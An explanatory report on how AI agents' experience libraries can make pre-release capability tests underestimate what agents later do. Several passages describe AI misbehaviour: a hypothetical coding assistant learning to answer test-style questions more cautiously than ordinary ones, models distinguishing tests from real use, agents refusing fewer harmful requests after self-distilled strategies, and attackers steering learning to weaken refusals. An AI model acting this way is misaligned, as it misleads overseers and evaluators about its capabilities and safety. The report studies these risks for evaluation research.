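# Experience libraries and how far tests before release can underestimate AI agents

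## What a test before release claims, and what experience adds

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Developers test agents before release, partly to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Some agents now keep an experience library, a store of notes, skills and strategies that the agent writes from its own work, keeps outside the model and reads in later sessions. Such an agent can get better at its work after the test even though the model itself has not changed.

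Suppose a company builds an agent that looks for security faults in software. Before release, testers give it a set of hacking tasks while its store is empty, and it solves 40% of them. The company's safety policy requires much stricter safeguards only for agents that score above 50%, so the company releases this one with ordinary safeguards. A customer then runs the agent every working day for six months. In its store, the agent records which approaches failed, which scripts worked, and how certain kinds of software tend to break. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds) do not change. After the six months, someone repeats the original test with the full store in place, and the agent solves 55% of the tasks.

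The company is imaginary, but experiments have produced the same kind of improvement. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory store succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as an agent that discarded its feedback when both ran on Mistral Large, and 1.6 times as often when both ran on Claude Sonnet 5. The agent was given each task four times, so these figures apply to recurring work. The experiment did not measure performance on unfamiliar types of task.

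### The decision that rests on the test

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test, run before release, of what a model or agent can do. Developers or governments use the results to help decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Testers work on a snapshot, meaning the model and the agent set-up as they are at the time. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to long exercises in which the agent must complete a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, from start to finish.

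The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically commit a company to particular safeguards once its models reach a stated threshold. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The imaginary company, by contrast, was less cautious because its result looked clear.

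The company wanted its test to give an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for producing an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. By that definition, a result of 40% means that the model will score no more than 40% when the customer uses it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test result on its own gives only a lower bound on an agent's abilities. If an agent breaks into a test server, that proves it can break into that server, whatever later tests find. A failure shows only that the agent did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. It might have succeeded with other prompts or tools, and there is no principled method for telling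 whether testers have got the best out of a model.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from cybersecurity. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, which are faults that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is the software that supplies a model's tools and runs it step by step. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The first result therefore underestimated what the model could do by a factor of at least 14.

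In-context learning, in which a model learns from its current input without any change to its weights, makes a ceiling on a system's abilities even harder to establish. A dangerous task usually requires several skills, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with some of them might learn the rest in context. Even a system that narrowly fails the test for every skill could plausibly learn to do the task this way. An experience library steadily adds material for this learning, because the notes an agent writes in one session become input in the next.

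### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work testers do with prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to get a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and what the same model would achieve with better elicitation. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks, the gap on single attempts was at least 66 percentage points.

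Some of the causes are mundane. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a score understated what an agent could do because tools were missing, instructions from different parts of the set-up contradicted each other, or graders counted a refusal as a failure. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused an underestimate of nearly 50% on a measure of consistency over five attempts.

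How hard testers should try is less clear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a model would reach with about as much post-training enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Post-training enhancement is anything added after the main training that raises performance, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better prompts, or more computing power at the time of use. The paper concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. It also warns that a technique discovered after a model's wide release may show that the model was released with too few safeguards.

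The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires its signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The summary's examples are test-time computing power, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They do not include an experience library built up over months of work, although a tester could reasonably treat one as part of the expected use.

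A standard based on a bad actor's effort accounts poorly for experience. Testers can imagine an attacker who spends a month improving prompts, and can try to do the same. But the store in the opening case grew without an attacker, through ordinary work for a customer who had no interest in the agent's hacking score. Barnett and Thiergart make a related distinction between misuse and misalignment. For misuse, testers need to find only what human users could draw out of a system, but a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had found.

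In *Frontier Lag*, a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one test configuration. They cite work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version. On this view, "the agent solves 40% of the hacking tasks" is shorthand for a longer statement that also gives the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the fact that the experience store was empty.

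### Whether the score predicts later ability

Here, a test is valid if its score predicts what the agent can do later in real deployment. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this predictive criterion validity, a term from measurement science.

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which concerns the step from the score to the capability, from external validity, which concerns the step from the capability to real use. A scoring bug damages internal validity. Which kind of validity an empty store affects depends on what the test is meant to measure, as their remark about computing budgets shows. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a tight budget that cuts the agent off makes the measurement invalid. If the benchmark explicitly measures one model with one budget, the measurement is sound, and the problem arises only when someone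 applies the result to other conditions. Similarly, the company's 40% may be an accurate measurement of the snapshot with its empty store, but it is a poor forecast of month six.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, "evaluation gap", for the problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They trace the gap partly to benchmarks that don't measure the ability they are meant to, and partly to the variety of real use, which no set of tests can fully anticipate. Scores can also miss differences that matter to users. In one study they describe, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

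Much of the evidence in the *Safety Report* concerns scores that are too high. Tests often overstate an agent's practical usefulness because controlled tasks leave out the complications of real work. One agent wrote code that worked but needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. An experience library has the opposite effect, causing tests to underestimate the agent, and both errors can affect the same agent. It may do worse than its score suggests in its first week with a customer, when everything is unfamiliar, and better in month six on work it has seen many times. The report also warns of underestimates unrelated to memory. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

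### Four levels of learning after release

Agents can change after release in several ways, some longer-lasting than others. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should track how a system changes over time. It distinguishes three levels of learning, in addition to a "frozen" system that does not learn.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
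|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that answers every question independently |
| In-context | The text in the model's current input | Until the session ends | A chatbot that applies a correction from earlier in the conversation |
| Storage-based | Files or a database outside the model | Across sessions | A coding agent that keeps a file of notes on past errors |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights, or the architecture of the agent | Across sessions | A system that updates its weights from what happens in use |

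The formal definition gives each system an internal state, which may include past inputs, memories and weights, and the system's output depends on both this state and the question. In a frozen system the state stays fixed, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. In systems that learn from experience, the state changes, and the same question may bring a different answer in June than in January. The definition excludes one-off events, such as a developer releasing a new version or a user deciding to fine-tune a model, because they are not continuous and automatic like learning from experience.

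Everything that follows concerns the storage-based level. The model's weights do not change at this level, but the system as a whole is not frozen in the sense used by Pacchiardi and colleagues. The two senses of "frozen" are easy to confuse. A developer can truthfully report that the model has not changed since the test even though the agent that customers use has changed a good deal. The levels also combine. When an agent opens its notes at the start of a task, the notes become part of its current input, and it learns from them in context.

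Storage-based learning can happen separately for each user or centrally for all users, so one tested snapshot may become thousands of agents with different histories or a single agent with a very long history.

### Three sources of underestimate

Suppose again that an agent scores higher in month six than it did before release. Part of the difference may be an elicitation gap, meaning that the testers could have obtained a better score at the time but did not. Another part may come from experience, in the form of notes and skills that did not exist during testing. The rest may come from tools and permissions that someone has given the agent since then.

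Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) explains why tools and permissions deserve separate treatment. It distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, meaning the full set of behaviours it could exhibit, from its available affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has at a given time for affecting the world. For example, a model may have the skills to attack a remote server but be unable to do so until someone gives it internet access. Apollo Research recommends auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. Such a proposal is made deliberately at a particular time, so it is a natural occasion for a check. An experience library grows a little with every task, so its growth offers no obvious occasion for one.

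In principle, testers can separate the three by changing one thing at a time. They can measure the elicitation gap by improving the prompts and scaffolding while leaving the store empty and the tools unchanged. They can measure the effect of experience by filling the store in the original set-up, and the effect of the new tools by adding only those tools to the original agent.

The gains from better testing and from experience may not simply add together, however. Suppose better prompting would have raised the company's agent from 40% to 46% on the day of the test. If the agent later discovered the same techniques in its daily work and wrote them down, the testers could have achieved up to 6 of the 15 points it gained from its store, and a more thorough test would have left less for experience to add. New tools can instead leave more for experience to add, because they give an agent new kinds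 of work to learn from. One of the main disputes about experience libraries is how much of the later improvement thorough testers could have captured in advance.

Some items in a store are also hard to categorise. Pacchiardi and colleagues list factual knowledge separately from capabilities, and give a memorised access key as an example. An agent that has noted down the key to a server gained it through experience, but the key works like a permission. The agent is no better at hacking than before, yet it can now do something it could not do in the test.

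### Gain and normalised gain

To measure what experience adds, testers run the same agent on the same tasks under two conditions. In a stateless run the agent meets each task with no record of earlier ones. In a stateful run it keeps what it learned from them. The difference between the scores is the gain, a measure defined by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*:

gain = stateful score − stateless score

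The gain from experience has to be measured against the same agent's stateless score. A strong agent may score highly without learning anything, and a weak one may improve a lot and still score lower. Subtracting the stateless score removes the effects of the agent's starting ability and the difficulty of the tasks, which affect both runs alike. The gain is negative if the notes mislead the agent into doing worse than it would have without them.

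The same gain can mean different things at different starting points, since an agent that already scores 90% has little room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the room that was available, as education researchers had done earlier in a survey of mechanics tests taken by some 6,000 physics students:

normalised gain = (stateful score − stateless score) ÷ (highest possible score − stateless score)

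The agent in the opening case has a stateless score of 0.40 and a stateful score of 0.55, out of a possible 1.0, so its gain is 0.15. It could have gained at most 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. If it had started at 0.80 and reached 0.95, the gain would still have been 0.15, but the normalised gain would have been 75%.

Ratios such as those in *Learning on the Job* need the same care. An agent that goes from 0.05 to 0.13 multiplies its score by 2.6 but gains 0.08, a normalised gain of about 8%. The agent in the opening case gained nearly twice as much, although it multiplied its score by less than 1.4.

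A decision about safeguards depends on whether the stateful score passes the danger level. The company had set that level at 0.50, and the agent crossed it with no change to the model. The formula also gives the smallest normalised gain needed to reach the danger level, which is the distance from the test score to that level divided by the room for improvement. Here that is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%. The agent would have needed a gain of 37.5% if it had scored 0.20 in the test, but only about 4% if it had scored 0.48.

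## How an agent's experience library works

The agent in the opening case gained 15 points while its weights stayed the same, so whatever it had learned must have reached the model as text in its input. How an agent writes, selects and corrects that text affects which abilities can grow after release and how an experience library can make an agent worse.

### The cycle

Experience libraries differ in their details, but most follow some version of the same cycle:

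1. The agent acts on a task, and the surrounding software logs what it observes and does.
2. The agent receives feedback, such as an error message, a test result or a correction from a user.
3. A language model, often the one that did the task, distils the log into a short unit of experience, such as a rule, a warning or a script.
4. The software stores the unit outside the model.
5. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the units that seem relevant and reads them along with the task.
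6. The agent or a separate process revises units that have proved wrong and deletes those that are out of date.

The third step is necessary because raw logs are too long and noisy to apply directly to a new task (Ouyang, Yan et al., *ReasoningBank*, 2025). But the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what later tasks will need (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026). Anthropic tested several of its Claude models on the game Pokémon Red (summarised in 杨, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, 2026). An old model, Sonnet 3.7, recorded every battle, item and character. It had 413 files after 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them, and won one badge. The much newer Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is also the stronger model in general, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from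 the notes.

Retrieval can fail even when the store holds the right unit. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries, and did so before seeing the task. The selection included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

Researchers have paid less attention to the last step. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

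### The formal version

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, express the cycle in a short formula:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The new task |
| M | The whole store, a set of experience units E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ |
| M(x) | The part of the store that the agent retrieves for task x |
| [x; M(x)] | The task with the retrieved units added to it |
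| θ | The model's weights |
| π_θ | The model with those weights, which turns an input into an output |
| y | The output, such as an answer or the next action |

Each unit E comes from a pair (τ, r), where τ is the log of one task and r is the feedback on it. When the agent finishes a task, the software adds the new unit to M and leaves θ unchanged. In the online setting, this continues throughout deployment. In the offline setting, developers build M in advance from a fixed set of examples, and the agent can then read M but not change it.

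A pre-deployment evaluation with an empty store measures the output when M(x) is empty. The stateful run that defines the gain uses the same π_θ and x, but with a non-empty M(x).

M can grow indefinitely, but M(x) is usually limited in size. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the agent retrieved three units at each step, so a store of 10,000 units helps more than a store of 100 only if the three units retrieved from it are better. Some agents instead browse a folder of notes and choose which files to open, so M(x) depends on the model's judgement about where to look.

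The formula covers only storage-based learning, one of the levels set out earlier. Anthropic defines agent memory just as narrowly, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese account of its research. The company also excludes compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so it can keep working.

### Facts, procedures and strategies

The contents of an experience library fall roughly into three kinds, which differ in how much they could help with tasks the agent has never seen.

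Facts describe a particular environment. An agent might note which table in a company's database holds customer orders, or which server runs the payroll system. Such a note can help with any task in that environment, including new ones, but is useless elsewhere.

Procedures describe how to do something, either as written steps or as code the agent can run. They help wherever the same sub-task comes up. An agent can also combine procedures, so two of them may together complete a task that neither covers alone.

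Strategies are general advice, such as looking at sample data before relying on a column's name. They could apply most widely, even in an environment the agent has never encountered. But they may also add the least, since a capable model already knows much general advice and a better prompt might have elicited it.

Stored facts can greatly improve an agent's daily work while barely changing its score on a test of dangerous capabilities. In the opening case, facts about the customer's systems could hardly have raised the agent's score on the original test, so the improvement would have had to come from its procedures and more general notes.

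### Research systems from Voyager to ACE

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs to carry out tasks, kept those that worked, and reused them in later tasks. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the systems that improve by accumulating executable skills. Reflexion, from the same year as Voyager, had the model write down in ordinary language what had gone wrong in a failed attempt and read that comment before trying again. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) groups Reflexion with methods that prepare text for a single interaction and so prevent knowledge from building up over the long term. ExpeL, published in 2024, came closer to a lasting library. It collected experience on a set of training tasks, extracted general insights, and consulted them on new tasks.

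In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a store of procedures for agents that navigate websites. Each entry, or workflow, describes a goal and lists a series of steps, each with the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and its action. A language model extracts the workflows and is instructed to find recurring sub-tasks and replace specific details with placeholders. For example, given an order for dry cat food, it would extract a routine for finding any product, with a placeholder for the product's name.

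In the online version, a model first judges whether the agent succeeded, and only runs judged successful produce workflows. The system keeps a separate collection for each website, which limits what the agent has to read. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent learned to find a place by name, then used those steps to start a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code.

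ReasoningBank, the system of Ouyang and colleagues, stores strategies as items, each with a title, a one-sentence description, and content that sets out the reasoning or advice. For a new task, the software converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the past experiences with the most similar numbers, and adds their items to the agent's instructions. After the task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system draws strategies to repeat from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. When the researchers gave ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory failed runs from a shopping site, ReasoningBank's success rate rose by about three points, while Agent Workflow Memory's fell by about two.

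ReasoningBank's items can become more general as experience accumulates. In one case, its advice on finding information about a particular user at first covered which links to follow and eventually included checking the results against the task's requirements. In an extended version, the agent attempts each task several times and compares the attempts before it writes anything down. The basic system adds new items to the store but has no step for removing old ones.

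Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on revision in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE). They studied an earlier system that rewrote its entire store after every task. At one step the store held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no store at all. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

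ACE avoids it by making small changes. It divides the work among three roles, which can all use the same model:

- The Generator attempts the task and marks which stored entries helped or misled it.
- The Reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
- The Curator turns the lessons into new entries or corrections.

Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it has proved helpful or harmful. Ordinary software, without a language model, merges changes into the library, so one bad rewrite cannot erase everything. A further step compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates.

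### Memory and consolidation in products

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a memory tool that gives developers this kind of store. The tool gives Claude a folder of text files on the developer's own systems, and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete them. Claude therefore does its own distilling, retrieving and revising as it works. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Memory tool*, Claude automatically receives an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and a warning that it could lose any unsaved progress. The documentation also suggests clearing out files that have gone unread for a long time. For software projects, it advises marking a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test, so that later sessions can trust the record.

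A later service, Claude Managed Agents, runs agents on Anthropic's infrastructure and lets several of them share a store. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can make an organisation-wide store read-only while letting agents write to a separate store for each user. An audit log shows which agent and session produced each memory, and developers can return to an earlier version. Other products also use skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for a type of task. People write many of these by hand, but memory can reduce this work. Netflix's agents, for example, carry forward insights and human corrections, so staff don't have to add them to prompts and skills themselves.

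Other AI systems have similar features. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes OpenClaw, an agent that keeps lasting context in files, and Mem0, a program that extracts information for use in later sessions. Since August 2026, Claude's consumer memory has covered both chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*).

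Consolidation means rereading logs and notes offline to correct, merge and reorganise a store. Anthropic introduced it in Managed Agents in May 2026 under the name "dreaming". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memories, looks for patterns, and updates the store. Reading many sessions together lets it find a mistake that several agents keep making, which no single agent could recognise from its own work. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. According to notes from an Anthropic workshop published by A2X, the process assigns one sub-agent to each session and writes a new store, leaving the old one intact.

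According to 杨, dreaming can also link notes into a kind of wiki, fill gaps that earlier sessions left, and choose a few important memories for the agent to read at the start of every session. That selection has to stay short because too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following instructions. Consolidation also takes extra computing time and does not always improve results. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task that a search for a single document could mostly solve, according to a Korean summary of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

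Rereading the logs lets an agent correct errors in its notes. In the Pokémon experiments, Claude noted the wrong location for a building. It trusted the note and kept making the same mistake without getting any further. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original log and corrected the error, and it later got through that part of the game. If the agent had kept only its notes, it would have had nothing to check them against.

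In *ENGRAM*, Yang and colleagues use "consolidation" to mean a more drastic step, training the model's weights on the stored experience. Their system removes a skill's records from the store only if the retrained model, working without them, passes a comparison with the original model working with them. Such an agent has moved from storage-based to parameter-based learning, so its developer can no longer say that the model is unchanged since the test.

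### Three sessions with an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench*, the source of the definition of gain, includes a task that shows the whole cycle. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes. The three sessions below are a simplified, invented version of this task, with one question each.

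**Session 1.** The question asks how many verified purchases in Electronics cost less than $20. The store is empty. The agent lists the tables, looks at sample rows from several of them, and works out that `g2_reviews` covers Electronics and that the column `vrf` marks verified purchases. Prices such as 1999 suggest that the database records them in cents, so the agent counts rows with a price below 2000. It has used 12 queries, which leaves 20% of the budget. The benchmark accepts the answer, and the agent writes four notes:

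- Fact: `g2_reviews` holds Electronics, and `vrf` marks verified purchases.
- Fact: Electronics prices are in cents. An accepted answer confirmed this.
- Procedure: a query that counts purchases by price, with placeholders for the table and the limit.
- Strategy: look at a few sample rows before relying on any column.

**Session 2.** The next question is how many unverified purchases in Electronics cost more than $100. The agent retrieves the two facts and the stored query, changes the conditions, and gets an accepted answer after three queries, saving 80% of the budget. A stateless agent would have to explore the database again. Asawa and colleagues illustrate the task with the same fourfold fall in the number of queries.

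**Session 3.** Someone has since renamed the `g2_reviews` table and converted Electronics prices to dollars. The agent has to count the verified purchases in Electronics that cost less than $50. It retrieves its notes and runs the stored query, which fails because it uses the old table name. The agent finds the new name, corrects the note and runs the query again. This time the query runs without an error, but it still counts rows with a price below 5000. Almost every product costs less than $5,000, so the count includes nearly all verified purchases in Electronics. The number looks plausible. The agent submits it after four queries, and the benchmark rejects it.

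An agent with an empty store would probably have looked at some sample rows, seen prices such as 49.99, and answered correctly after a dozen queries. The experienced agent answered faster but incorrectly, because it relied on its note about cents. Its more general strategy note was still good advice, and following it would have revealed the problem with one extra query.

The agent learns only that its answer was wrong. Because the note about cents has worked before, the agent may attribute the error to the renamed table and add a second false note to the first. Asawa and colleagues observed a related failure in leading models, which often kept relying on early mistaken assumptions about the database even after learning that their answers were incorrect. If the agent instead rechecks its assumptions against fresh rows, it can replace the old rule and record when it last confirmed the new one.

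Stale notes can do more harm than all the other notes do good. In a study that Bronsdon cites, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

### Where the feedback comes from

In the first session, the agent stored a guess about prices as a rule after its answer was accepted. Without that feedback, it would have stored only a guess. In Anthropic's experiments with the same database task, the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote only untested guesses, according to 杨. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the learning loop, and its memory file contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps.

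The most reliable feedback comes from a checker outside the agent, such as a test suite or a list of correct answers. In one test of ACE, the agent had to label items in financial documents with one of 139 categories. The base model scored 70.7%. When ACE learned during the test, it scored 76.7% with access to the correct answers and 67.3% without them. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the store when reliable feedback is missing. But on tasks using simulated apps, ACE improved even without correct answers, because the agent could learn from whether its code ran or crashed.

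Users can supply knowledge that no automatic checker has, such as how a particular company wants its reports to look. But they correct only the errors they notice, so a satisfied user may have approved a wrong answer. Managed Agents offers a partial substitute for user feedback. The developer describes what good work looks like, and a separate grader compares the output with that description. The grader is not given the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument in it cannot affect the grade.

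The agent's own judgement is the easiest feedback to obtain and the most likely to be wrong, yet it can be good enough. The model that judges success for ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent's success rate was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, although a perfect judge gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE by deliberately inserting harmful lessons. With one harmful round in every five, the agent still scored 76.1% on the financial labels, well above the base model. It fell below the base model, to 66.7%, only when every round was harmful.

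These results suggest that a store can tolerate a fair number of bad lessons as long as it keeps gaining good ones. It should therefore improve most readily in work where success is easy to recognise. The agent in the opening case had that advantage, because it could usually tell whether an attempt to exploit a security fault had worked.

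## The view that a one-time test describes a system that soon changes

By month six, the customer in the opening case was using a system that nobody had tested. Some researchers think a better test of the snapshot could not have solved this problem, because any such test describes a system that will soon change. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their paper distinguishing the levels of learning.

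### From one snapshot to many diverging copies

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluators test the snapshot and treat the results as true of the system that every user will meet. This is sound only if the system behaves alike over time and across users.
2. A system that learns from experience breaks both assumptions, because its response to a request depends on its earlier sessions.
3. Copies of one release therefore drift apart, since each copy meets different users, tasks and tool outputs.
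4. Developers also calibrate their monitoring on tests of the snapshot, so the monitors inherit the same error.

Copies of an agent can diverge quickly because each copy's output affects its later experience. Users react to its answers, and the agent often chooses which tool to call next. Two copies that differ slightly in their first week may therefore face quite different tasks in their second.

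Developers rely on monitoring to catch what testing missed, but an agent's learning can make both the test and the monitor outdated. A monitor might read a model's written reasoning and flag patterns that looked suspicious in the snapshot. After the agent has learned for months, the monitor may flag requests that the agent now handles correctly and miss kinds of failure that did not exist when the developer set it up.

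Repeating tests after every update would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user. Stephanie Chan made a similar argument in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, adding that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose following an agent's trajectory instead, with simulated experience before release and forecasts afterwards.

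### Drift, steering and changes in capability

A learning system can become dangerous through ordinary use, without anyone intending it. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding system that, much like the agent in the opening case, becomes fluent in exploit techniques while helping a security researcher with legitimate work. An attacker can also steer the learning deliberately, for example by sending a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring that gradually weaken the system's refusals. The system could also steer its own learning.

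To assess drift, testers need to know how likely ordinary work is to lead to a dangerous state. Likelihood in ordinary work is not enough to assess steering, because an attacker will try to find a way to reach such a state, so testers need to know how much effort that would take. The danger may also continue after the attack ends, since the system keeps what it has learned.

Either process can change a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses requests. It can also change the system's capabilities in the three ways below.

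| Change in capability | What happens | Evidence that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced specialisation | The system improves in one field at the expense of others | Models fine-tuned on one field forget others |
| Cross-domain transfer | Improvement in one capability raises seemingly unrelated ones | Adding code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language |
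| Capability degradation | Abilities erode after many turns or sessions | Models lose accuracy in very long conversations, and some kinds of fine-tuning weaken their reasoning |

Cross-domain transfer would undermine a test of dangerous capabilities the most, because someone watching the agent do its ordinary job would have no reason to expect a change in another field. But the evidence for it, like most of the evidence in the table, comes from training a model's weights. For stored experience, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only that such changes are plausible, and they report no case in which an experience library raised a dangerous capability.

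### Barez's coding assistant

Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, had described the problem a few months earlier in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It follows an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, shows limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, it continues to learn, and its weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

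Barez describes three ways in which the test results could go out of date over six months:

- CodeBot learns more about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them.
- It refuses less often, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of tests, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

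None of this requires an attacker. Barez compares the evaluation to a driving test for a car that keeps modifying itself. If the model were constantly retested, it would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

In experiments, agents with fixed weights have already come to refuse fewer harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45% after it was given strategies distilled from its earlier work. The success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Zhao and colleagues, whose formula for the cycle appears above, found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe. In their simulated household, every model they tested became less safe early on, and none recovered. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

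These results concern what agents are willing to do, which matters less for a test of capability. Evaluators often test a version of the model without its safety training, which accounts for the loss of refusals. They have no equally simple way to account for skills the agent has yet to learn.

### Whether a store counts as learning

Barez's essay is about changes to weights, and it explicitly distinguishes these from memory. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking up information, and its weights stay the same. If the information proves harmful, someone can delete the document that contains it. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights would be "brain surgery", which nobody can yet do reliably.

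Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, nevertheless count storage as a level of learning. Subramani, Arike and colleagues do too. Their series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, applies the term "continual learning" to any agent that receives lasting updates during deployment, and counts the note files that coding agents keep as an early form of it.

How urgent the problem looks depends on how continual learning is defined. In January 2026, Barez judged that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for leading models. If stores count as continual learning, it had already begun, since Anthropic had announced its memory tool in September 2025.

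The validity of a capability test depends on whether a store of experience can change the score. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used small models to compare text-based methods with methods that change the weights. Agents had to complete three-step tasks in an email application, where each step depended on the previous one. A text playbook built with ACE raised one model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised a smaller model's rate from zero to 40%, but it used successful runs by a stronger agent, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

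The same study also gives some support to Barez's distinction. When a model moved through three unrelated tasks, one text-based method improved its accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A method that changed the model's weights finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But the text-based methods put everything they learned into one prompt or playbook, and a store that retrieves different notes for different tasks might keep more of the gains.

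Experience libraries can hold rules for how to act as well as answers to look up. The agent in *Learning on the Job* stored rules for responding to customers' behaviour, and its memory system never received the hidden scenario behind each task.

### What deletion can undo

A store can therefore raise a score, and the old test result stays out of date while the store is in use. Deletion helps only after someone notices a problem, and people who rely on an outdated result may not look for one.

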